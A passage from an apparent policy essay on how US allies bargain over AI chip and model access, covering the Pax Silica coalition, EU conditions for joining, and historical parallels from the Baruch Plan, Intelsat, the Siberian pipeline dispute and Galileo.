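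Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were on the favoured list. Poland's chip imports were capped and Germany's were not, although the two countries share a single market in which goods move freely. Two European commissioners objected on the day the rule came out, arguing that chip sales to the EU were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Nvidia also objected. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It cited the burden on American companies and the insult to dozens of countries in the second group.

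The United States dropped the caps without any concession from the capped countries, but their objections played only a small part. American chipmakers and cloud companies had lobbied hard against the rule, and a new president had no reason to defend his predecessor's policy. The countries' objections probably made the decision easier.

The old rule's withdrawal also left some countries worse off. The 18 allies lost a published right to buy chips, and all other countries lost a published list of conditions for buying more. The Cairo Review expected deals with individual governments to follow, and the Gulf agreements were the largest of these. Qatar's 300,000 chips are at least six times the basic cap it would have faced, although the old rule had separate limits for the American companies that will operate most of them. A country with no sovereign wealth fund and no military base that Washington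 needs has less to offer. Bilateral bargaining favours Qatar over Portugal, which faced the same cap under the old rule.

### Pax Silica

The Trump administration's own coalition, Pax Silica, asks for much less than either of these controls. It began in December 2025 as an agreement to secure the supply chains behind AI. Its seven founders were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to Kertai (2026) in *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India were among those that joined in early 2026. Ten more, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Kazakhstan and Panama, signed at a summit in June. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, counted 24 members after the summit, and Kertai counted 25 by August.

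Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads the initiative, told the Hudson Institute in January 2026 that opponents were using dependency "as a leash". He wants partners to align their policies on economic security. In remarks that Gizmodo quoted, he said they could then stop China from buying ports, highways and other transport routes.

The founding text, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints in full, does not commit signatories to that. They "intend" to cooperate on screening investments, "seek" to build networks free from control by "entities of concern", and promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. Two days after the summit, Singapore's digital ministry described the declaration as non-binding (MDDI, 2025).

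Some governments apparently wanted it softer still. The Lithuanian government's website carries another version of the *Pax Silica Declaration*, undated and with no mention of Trump. It refers to reducing "excessive" dependencies, where the founders' version had "coercive" ones. It also no longer describes market-distorting overcapacity as "state-backed", and it omits the references to countries and entities of concern. The promise to endeavour to provide access is unchanged. It isn't public who asked for the edits, but every important one makes the text less obviously about China, and the United States gave up little by accepting them.

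The position of the most valuable partners is consistent with the idea that partners have more bargaining power when they are harder to replace. The Netherlands, home to the only maker of EUV lithography machines, attended the first summit but did not sign until June. It may have been holding out for better terms or waiting for a common EU position. Taiwan, which makes most leading-edge chips, endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement.

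Partners have received little money. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, enough to buy about 8,000 H100s at 2025 prices. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Investors from Japan, Singapore and the Emirates may add to the fund, in which case some of the money for partners would come from partner countries themselves. The department also proposed spending up to $50 million on a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Panama would get faster handling of approved shipments, and the United States could get data that helps it catch smuggled chips.

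In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean calls Pax Silica a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which each country signs the common declaration and then makes its own deals with Washington. This lets the United States ask each partner for whatever it does best. It also keeps the partners from bargaining together, which is how replaceable suppliers could have won better terms. Bean supports the initiative but finds few tangible results so far, and he warns that it will fail to keep countries away from Chinese technology unless partners see clear benefits. The cargo system's second phase may include countries that have not joined, such as Indonesia, so some benefits may be available without signing the declaration.

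Individual deals can also require more of a partner than the declaration does. The United States and the Philippines plan an industrial park for AI supply chains on the island of Luzon. *'Make Pax Silica deal public'* (Rosete, 2026) reports demands in the Philippines that the government publish the terms on territorial control, legal jurisdiction, tax and the exemptions from regulation it would grant.

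On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration in San Francisco and proposed five working groups, including one on technology security. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* notes that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. All nine partners had joined the coalition by early 2026. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands had not joined and did not sign. If the working groups draft common rules for controlling technology, the nine partners may have a say that the EU and its members lack.

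Chatham House describes Pax Silica as a "coalition of capabilities" whose members exchange economic benefits rather than share a common purpose. It cites the argument that such a coalition might eventually be stronger than one built on shared values. That could be true where partners do benefit, but a country that joined for the benefits has no other reason to stay if it doesn't receive them. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments have decided to join Pax Silica, work with the United States where they can and "build around what we can't".

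### The EU's conditions

The EU's requests are the best documented of any partner's. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* describes a statement that the European Commission sent to member governments before they approved entry into Pax Silica in June 2026. The Commission would join on the basis that the declaration was not legally binding and that the EU would keep its regulatory autonomy, export controls and foreign investment screening. Washington also assured the Commission that Pax Silica would not replace the work of the G7.

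Much of the negotiation was among Europeans. France was the loudest sceptic and portrayed the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. Several governments feared that Washington would try to divide them, and they obtained a promise that the Commission would seek guidance from the Council of the EU, where member governments sit. Finland and Sweden had already signed individually, and Italy was reportedly considering it. The Commission argued for joining as a bloc, and by Shapley's arithmetic it was right, because Washington could replace most EU countries but not the Netherlands. But Germany and the Netherlands also signed individually, so Washington can still deal with them separately.

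MLex's *EU splits on US-led initiative* reported that governments were weighing access to AI chips against the risk to the EU's independence as they faced the prospect of new US export controls. The Commission told them that a joint EU-US statement from August 2025 guaranteed access to advanced chips, and said it would ask Washington to confirm this.

The word "guaranteed" overstated the American commitment. In the joint statement, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. In return, the United States said only that it would try to facilitate the exports once the EU's security requirements matched its own. The assurance also covered chips, while the cut-off nine days after the planned approval applied to models.

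The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as part of Europe's pursuit of "tech sovereignty". The European Parliament had no vote on the declaration because it is non-binding. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) explains that a binding agreement on these subjects would have needed Parliament's consent. Avoiding a vote made entry quicker, but the Commission couldn't use the threat of rejection by Parliament to get a stronger supply clause. The article also argues that Europe could find it hard to leave even without a legal obligation to stay, because European companies may come to rely on the coalition's training programmes and suppliers may treat countries outside it as less reliable.

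### Whether the EU bargained over its laws

The EU's refusal in July 2026 to negotiate over its laws concerned a planned technology dialogue, but its dispute with Washington had started before it joined Pax Silica. Helberg had spoken of "real material policy and philosophical differences" with the EU over AI. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* quoted Julia Hess, a researcher at the think tank Interface, who thought the United States was pressing the EU to relax its rules to qualify. An opinion article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, mentioned reports that Washington had asked the EU to stop enforcing its AI Act altogether.

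The EU joined the coalition without repealing any laws. But Tanner and colleagues note that in the summer of 2026 it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, while letting the transparency rules take effect on 2 August. Chatham House attributes Europe's retreat from regulation to pressure from industry, worries about growth and fear of an American backlash. It is not known how much of the delay was due to the United States. If the EU would have delayed the duties anyway, the United States got something it wanted without having to bargain for it. Otherwise, the EU did bargain over its laws, though not in any agreement it signed.

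Other partners have accepted American language on regulation more openly. India signed a bilateral addendum in which the two governments wished to move beyond "the paralysis of fear", according to Asianet Newsable. At the June summit, thirty-five countries signed a *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, in which they aim to champion a "pro-growth regulatory environment". Estonia, an EU member, became an observer in Pax Silica and signed its declaration on AI the same week, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). A government could sign all of these documents and keep every safety law it has, but Washington could later cite the wording to argue that a particular law breaks the spirit of what a partner signed.

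### Coalitions without the leader

Governments that want limits on AI have tried to organise without the United States. At the Paris summit of February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* described their refusal as perhaps more significant than the text. France tried again on 9 November 2026 with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reported that month that signatories promise to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

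Company signatures partly make up for the missing government's, because the companies own the models that the other signatories want to test. But an American company can keep a promise to allow outside testing only as long as the US government permits it, as British testers found in September.

The UN, by contrast, has too many members. All 193 states could attend its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and the United States sent a White House adviser to speak about adoption and growth. According to the UN's scientific panel, the United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. In Shapley's terms, a coalition to limit frontier AI without either country creates almost no value for its members to divide. Chatham House adds that the UN decides by consensus, which tends to limit agreements to what the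 least willing member will accept.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on 23 November for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera. The Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. In the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Like Washington's partners, many of the governments Guterres needs want a coalition to give them access to the technology, which the UN cannot provide.

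### The concessions that recur

Partners have asked the United States for similar things in each case, but they have not been equally successful.

| What partners want | What they have received | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions | The Netherlands and Japan escaped the wider American equipment rule of December 2024 | Washington can change the list |
| Delay | The Dutch controls of 2023 began almost 11 months after the American ones | It runs out |
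| Guaranteed supply | American promises to "endeavor" to provide or facilitate it | No penalty for a cut-off |
| A voice in the rules | Dutch and Japanese control of their own licences; Pax Silica's working groups | No vote on American decisions |
| Tolerance of different domestic law | The EU kept its regulatory autonomy | Pressure continues outside the agreement |

Washington gives something up when it grants partners exemptions, delay or tolerance, but these concessions don't limit what it can do next. An enforceable supply guarantee or a vote would, and no partner has publicly obtained either. Partners in Intelsat, the satellite organisation the United States founded in 1964, did get votes. A state with go-it-alone power has little reason to grant votes while partners will sign on in return for smaller concessions.

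Washington could make a smaller promise, to give its Pax Silica partners 90 days' notice before any future cut-off, except in emergencies, which it would have to explain to them. The November 2026 rule on remote access gave data centres that serve Chinese companies 90 days to apply for a licence, while allied users of American models got no notice in June. Under this promise, Washington would keep the right to restrict models, but partners would have time to switch to something else and could easily tell whether it had kept its word.

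## What earlier technological leads bought

The outcomes of four American technological leads are now known. One was in satellites, where partners got votes in the shared organisation, Intelsat. The United States also tried to trade its monopoly on atomic weapons for international control in 1946, to use its turbine technology to stop a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, and to talk Europe out of building a rival to GPS. Four cases from one country can't establish a general rule, but they show how long these leads lasted and what the United States got for them.

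### Atomic weapons and the Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, President Truman's negotiator, presented a plan for controlling atomic energy to a United Nations commission. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and American officials disagreed about how long that would last. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, recounts that the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected a Soviet bomb within three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought 20 years was more likely.

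Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium. The same plants could serve reactors or bombs, so inspectors visiting a national plant would have to guess its purpose. If the authority alone could run such plants, anyone else's plant would be a violation, whatever it was used for.

The order of steps was less generous. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said the control system had to be working, with punishments fixed, before the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over everything it knew. He also wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to lose their veto over punishing violators. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic bombs, destroy existing ones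 within three months and work out controls afterwards, and the permanent members would keep their veto.

Baruch's and Gromyko's plans each asked one side to give up its protection first. Suppose the Soviet Union valued a world without atomic bombs at 60, one in which both countries had them at 40, and one in which only the United States had them at 0. Under Baruch's plan, it would abandon its bomb project early and be left with 0 if the United States then kept its bombs. It should have accepted only if it thought the chance of the United States giving them up was better than two in three. Gromyko's plan put the United States in much the same position, because it would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check for Soviet ones, and neither government trusted the other nearly enough to go first.

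The veto probably mattered less than the dispute over it suggests, because punishing a great power would have meant war under any voting rule. Wu cites the argument that Baruch's stand on the veto let the Soviet Union oppose the plan without discussing its substance. In 1947 the Soviet Union suggested that the control body might decide some matters by majority vote, but the United States did not explore the offer.

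At the end of December 1946 the commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Better terms might not have won Soviet agreement to the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin had begun a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and that Gromyko said decades later he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies without outside control. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021)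 calls the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes.

But the United States did little to test Soviet intentions. It exploded a bomb at Bikini Atoll less than a month after Baruch's speech, and it never specified the conditions under which it would give up its arsenal. Wu thinks American officials overrated both their leverage and the time they had. By January 1947 they also had a reason to hope the Soviets would refuse, because the army had shrunk so fast that the country relied on the bomb.

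The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 didn't stop communist governments from consolidating their hold on Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and East Germany. It may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but nobody can know whether Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

The American lead in atomic weapons also gave the United States a reason to withhold cooperation from an ally. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to full atomic collaboration after the war. In April 1946 Truman told the British that a later promise of "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science, and Congress soon outlawed any cooperation beyond that. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

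### Intelsat's votes

The American lead in communications satellites was also large, and the United States could have built the satellites alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) dates the first American communications satellite to 1958, the first Soviet one to 1965 and the first European one to 1974. Comsat, the company Congress created to build a global system, raised $200 million from investors and had ordered its first satellite before any partner signed.

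The United States chose to have partners in satellite communications before any of them pressed for a role. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space, and Washington wanted a quick success of its own that would also reach developing countries. AT&T, the telephone company, would probably have served only the profitable routes between rich countries if left to itself. The United States did need some help, because other countries had to build or permit ground stations, and an international body in which each country had one vote allocated the radio frequencies.

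European governments thought about threatening to build a rival system, realised they couldn't, and bargained as a bloc. The 1964 agreement gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes and made Comsat the manager. The partners got a share of the profits, free access to inventions and technical data, and the right to own their ground stations. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 percent of the votes on top of the American share. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so the United States needed some European support. The requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days for budgets, contracts and launches, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

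Europe's most valuable gain was a promise to renegotiate after a few years. European governments accepted weak terms until then because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. Washington cared most about the early decisions, such as which kind of satellite to use. Suppose control in the early years was worth 30 to the United States and 10 to Europe, and the reverse in the later years. Sharing control equally throughout would give each side 20, while giving the United States control in the early years and Europe control in the later ones would give each side 30.

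The second round of negotiations opened in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) capped any board member at 40 percent of the votes. Substantive decisions needed either the support of at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of their votes. The United States could therefore no longer block a decision unless three other governors joined it.

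Comsat also lost management of the system, after a transition that lasted until 1979. By then the United States had most of what it wanted. The network covered the world in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Soviet rival started two years later and stayed small, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade.

The United States was less accommodating about rockets. When France and West Germany needed an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellite, the United States agreed on condition that they not use the satellite to compete commercially with Intelsat. The condition strengthened the case for Ariane, a European rocket that first flew in 1979 and later won much of the commercial launch market.

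### An Intelsat for advanced AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that an organisation modelled on Intelsat build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The suggested founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay AI companies to do the work and ban all other frontier training on their territory.

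| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1971 text | Proposal for AGI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | 60.1%, never below 50.5% | 40% at most | 52% |
| Major decisions need | American votes plus 12.5%, or 8.5% for some after 60 days | Two-thirds of votes from at least four governors, or all but three governors | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
| Can the United States block them alone? | Yes | No | Yes |

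The United States could decide most matters by itself. Releasing a model's weights, deploying a model or changing its basic aims would need six of the nine founders, so any four could stop it. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have a switch to shut the data centres down. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could use the complete weights. These protections are much stronger than any partner has today, because they would work even if Washington broke its promises.

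China could join later but would not be a founder. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would get cheap access and a share of the profits whether or not they joined. Countries that refused could not trade in AI with the members.

Forethought itself warns that a project with nine governments could be slow enough to fall behind, and that more participants would make secrets harder to keep. It also warns that a single project could concentrate too much power, which well-regulated private companies might avoid. To make Washington share control, allies might have to threaten to withhold chips or lithography machines, ban their citizens from working on American projects, or build a rival project. Forethought concedes that many such demands look far-fetched now, but argues that governments would behave differently if they thought AGI was close.

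Another weakness is that the list of founders leaves out Taiwan in the hope that China will join, so the hardest supplier to replace would have no founder's vote.

### The Siberian pipeline and CoCom

CoCom, the Western committee on technology exports, began work in 1950 and later included Japan. Its members set the lists of restricted goods by unanimous agreement. American aid gave the United States a good deal of influence at first, but the allies got the lists shortened in 1954 and 1958, and in 1957 Britain abandoned the longer list that applied to China. CoCom mostly restricted goods that the allies themselves considered militarily dangerous, and they did not consider a gas pipeline to Western Europe to be one of them.

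In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law, and President Reagan responded by banning American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. European companies were building compressors for a $10 billion pipeline from Siberia, using designs licensed from General Electric. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the ban stopped General Electric from shipping the rotors these companies needed. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology, even where they had already signed contracts.

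Washington did not fully control the technology. A second paper by the Congressional Research Service (1982) explains that only one of General Electric's four European licensees, Alsthom-Atlantique in France, had the facilities to make the rotors itself. If the French government told it to go ahead, the other European companies might have another source of rotors.

European governments had strong reasons to resist. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* says they saw Soviet gas as a fairly cheap substitute for unreliable Middle Eastern oil, and the equipment orders as work for the unemployed. Unemployment was close to 20 percent in Clydebank, where the British licensee John Brown operated. A British minister told the House of Lords that it was unfair for Washington to sell grain to Moscow while its allies bore the cost of sanctions (Hansard, 1982). The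 United States offered American coal and Norwegian gas as substitutes, but RFE/RL reports that neither was available in sufficient quantity.

France and Britain ordered their companies to honour the contracts, so a company that obeyed Washington would have disobeyed its own government. West Germany and Italy also told their companies to proceed. In August a freighter left Le Havre with three compressors for the pipeline. *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S*, a newspaper report archived by Papers Past, says that Washington immediately barred American exports to Dresser France and Creusot-Loire, which had supplied the compressors.

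Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, less than five months after extending them. The allies agreed to study their dependence on Soviet gas, tighten controls on strategic technology and coordinate the credit they gave Moscow, though France immediately denied that it had joined any deal. Secretary of State George Shultz told the National Security Council that the talks had let the allies feel they weren't negotiating under duress, according to minutes published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. Soviet gas was flowing through the new pipeline by early 1984.

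Washington therefore went through a serious quarrel to get roughly what it might have got by asking. CoCom lasted until 1994, but companies did not always obey the controls its member governments had agreed on. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

### GPS and Galileo

The American military built GPS, launched its first satellite in 1978 and declared the full system ready in 1995. Anyone could use the civilian signal for free, but until May 2000 the military deliberately degraded its accuracy to about 100 metres. The Soviet Union had built a similar system, which Russia let decay in the 1990s, and Europe had no comparable system.

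A country that relied on GPS for aircraft, ships and bank transactions would be in serious trouble if the United States switched it off or degraded it in a crisis. In 1999 the European Commission proposed Galileo, a satellite navigation system under civilian control, which has cost more than €10 billion. As insurance, Galileo would be worth €10 billion if there were a 5 percent chance of a GPS cut-off that would cost Europe €200 billion.

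American officials said they saw no compelling need for Galileo, Europe's planned rival to GPS. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, warned European defence ministers that Galileo's signals might overlap with a new military GPS signal. The United States would then be unable to jam Galileo in a war zone without jamming its own signal. European governments still approved the money three months later. But in 2004 they agreed to change the signals, which gave Washington the military protection it wanted, and both sides agreed to make their civilian services compatible.

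The United States also made GPS more trustworthy. It stopped blurring the signal in 2000, and in 2007 it announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to blur it. It could still jam GPS locally, but it had given up one way of degrading the service for everyone. It did this partly because of Galileo and partly because users had already found ways to correct the blurred signal.

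Galileo began its first services in December 2016, eight years later than planned. The United States then lost the ability to leave Europe without satellite navigation, though GPS kept its users because an ordinary phone can combine signals from several systems. China, which had joined Galileo as a partner in 2003 but was excluded from sensitive parts of the work, completed its own global system in 2020.

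| Lead | How far ahead | What the United States wanted | What it got | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons | Four years | Controls in place before it gave up its bombs; no veto on punishment | A favourable vote but no agreement | Monopoly ended in 1949 |
| Communications satellites | 7 years over the Soviet Union, 16 over Europe | One global system under American management | Both, in return for votes and a promise to renegotiate | Majority vote until 1973, management until 1979 |
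| Pipeline turbines | One French company could make the key part | European companies to stop deliveries | Promises to study and coordinate trade | Under five months |
| Satellite navigation | 21 years between full GPS and Galileo's first services | No European rival, or one it could jam safely | Changes to Galileo's signals | Sole dependable supplier to Europe until 2016 |

### Which lessons carry over to AI

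The atomic case is the closest match for a safety agreement with China, because the leading country was asking its main rival to stop. If China had to admit inspectors and halt training before the United States gave up anything, it would face the same choice Moscow faced in 1946. Both countries would risk less if they took small steps at the same time.

A partial lead may make the problem easier than a monopoly did. In the earlier example, the Soviet Union got 0 if the process stopped halfway, because it would have no bomb. China already has models a few months behind the American ones, so it might get 30 if the process stopped halfway. It could then accept if it thought Washington had more than a one in three chance of finishing, instead of two in three. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, while AI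 has no obvious plateau like this. If a few months' lead can grow into a decisive one, 30 is too high. China might also be able to sabotage American data centres, whereas the Soviet Union had little hope of stopping the American bomb.

According to Wu, the Soviet Union habitually refused to negotiate about arms from an inferior position, and it delayed talks on strategic weapons until it had caught up. That counts against the hope that widening the lead will bring China to sign an agreement. The test-ban treaty of 1963 is a partial exception, since the Soviet Union was still behind in warheads, though it could by then destroy American cities.

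The United States also has much less time to negotiate over AI than it had over nuclear weapons. The UN commission took more than six months to vote on its first report, a small part of the four-year American nuclear monopoly. The American lead in AI models is only about six months, so a treaty would have to cover computing power or future models. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly on a dangerous technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with much weaker powers than Baruch wanted, is evidence for this.

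Intelsat is better evidence about allies than about rivals. It shows that a leader can keep control of the early decisions by promising partners more power later, and may honor that promise. But in 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the partners could count on being stronger when they renegotiated. The AGI proposal would put off the final terms until up to five years after AGI, or 2045 if that came sooner. By then the United States might be much stronger than its partners, which would make its promise to renegotiate harder to believe and the switches and divided weights more important than the votes.

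Washington would also have more trouble promising partners a share in AI than it had with Intelsat, because companies own today's leading models. In the 1960s the government owned the rockets, so it could decide who would run the satellites, and it kept AT&T from controlling the system. AI is also much easier to copy than a satellite system, so a partner that obtained a model's complete weights could copy them and leave.

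The pipeline dispute is most relevant to chipmaking equipment. An order to foreign companies works badly when their governments have more to gain by defying it and one of the companies can replace the American part. The Dutch and Japanese governments chose to cooperate on chip controls, partly because their toolmakers need American parts and customers year after year, whereas France only needed to ship a few finished compressors. Allies have even less room to defy Washington over AI models, because no European government could have ordered Anthropic's American staff to keep Fable 5 running.

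Because access to AI models is so easy to cut off, Galileo is a useful guide to how allies might respond. European governments paid for their own satellite navigation system even though GPS was free and Washington had never cut them off. AI users can download a Chinese model today instead of waiting 17 years for an alternative, as Europe did with Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski recall an internal Google memo, leaked in 2023, which argued that leading AI companies had "no moat" to keep competitors out. But a navigation satellite stays useful for a decade or more, while Europe would have to pay for a new frontier model every generation.

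In 2007 Washington made one kind of interference impossible instead of promising not to use it. Nothing equivalent has happened in AI so far. Washington could let an ally keep a working copy of an American model in a secure data centre under the ally's control, so that a later American order couldn't switch it off. The company that made the model would face a greater risk of theft, and Washington would lose the power to withdraw that version. It could still withhold the next one, so it would have more leverage than it has over Europe's satellite navigation.
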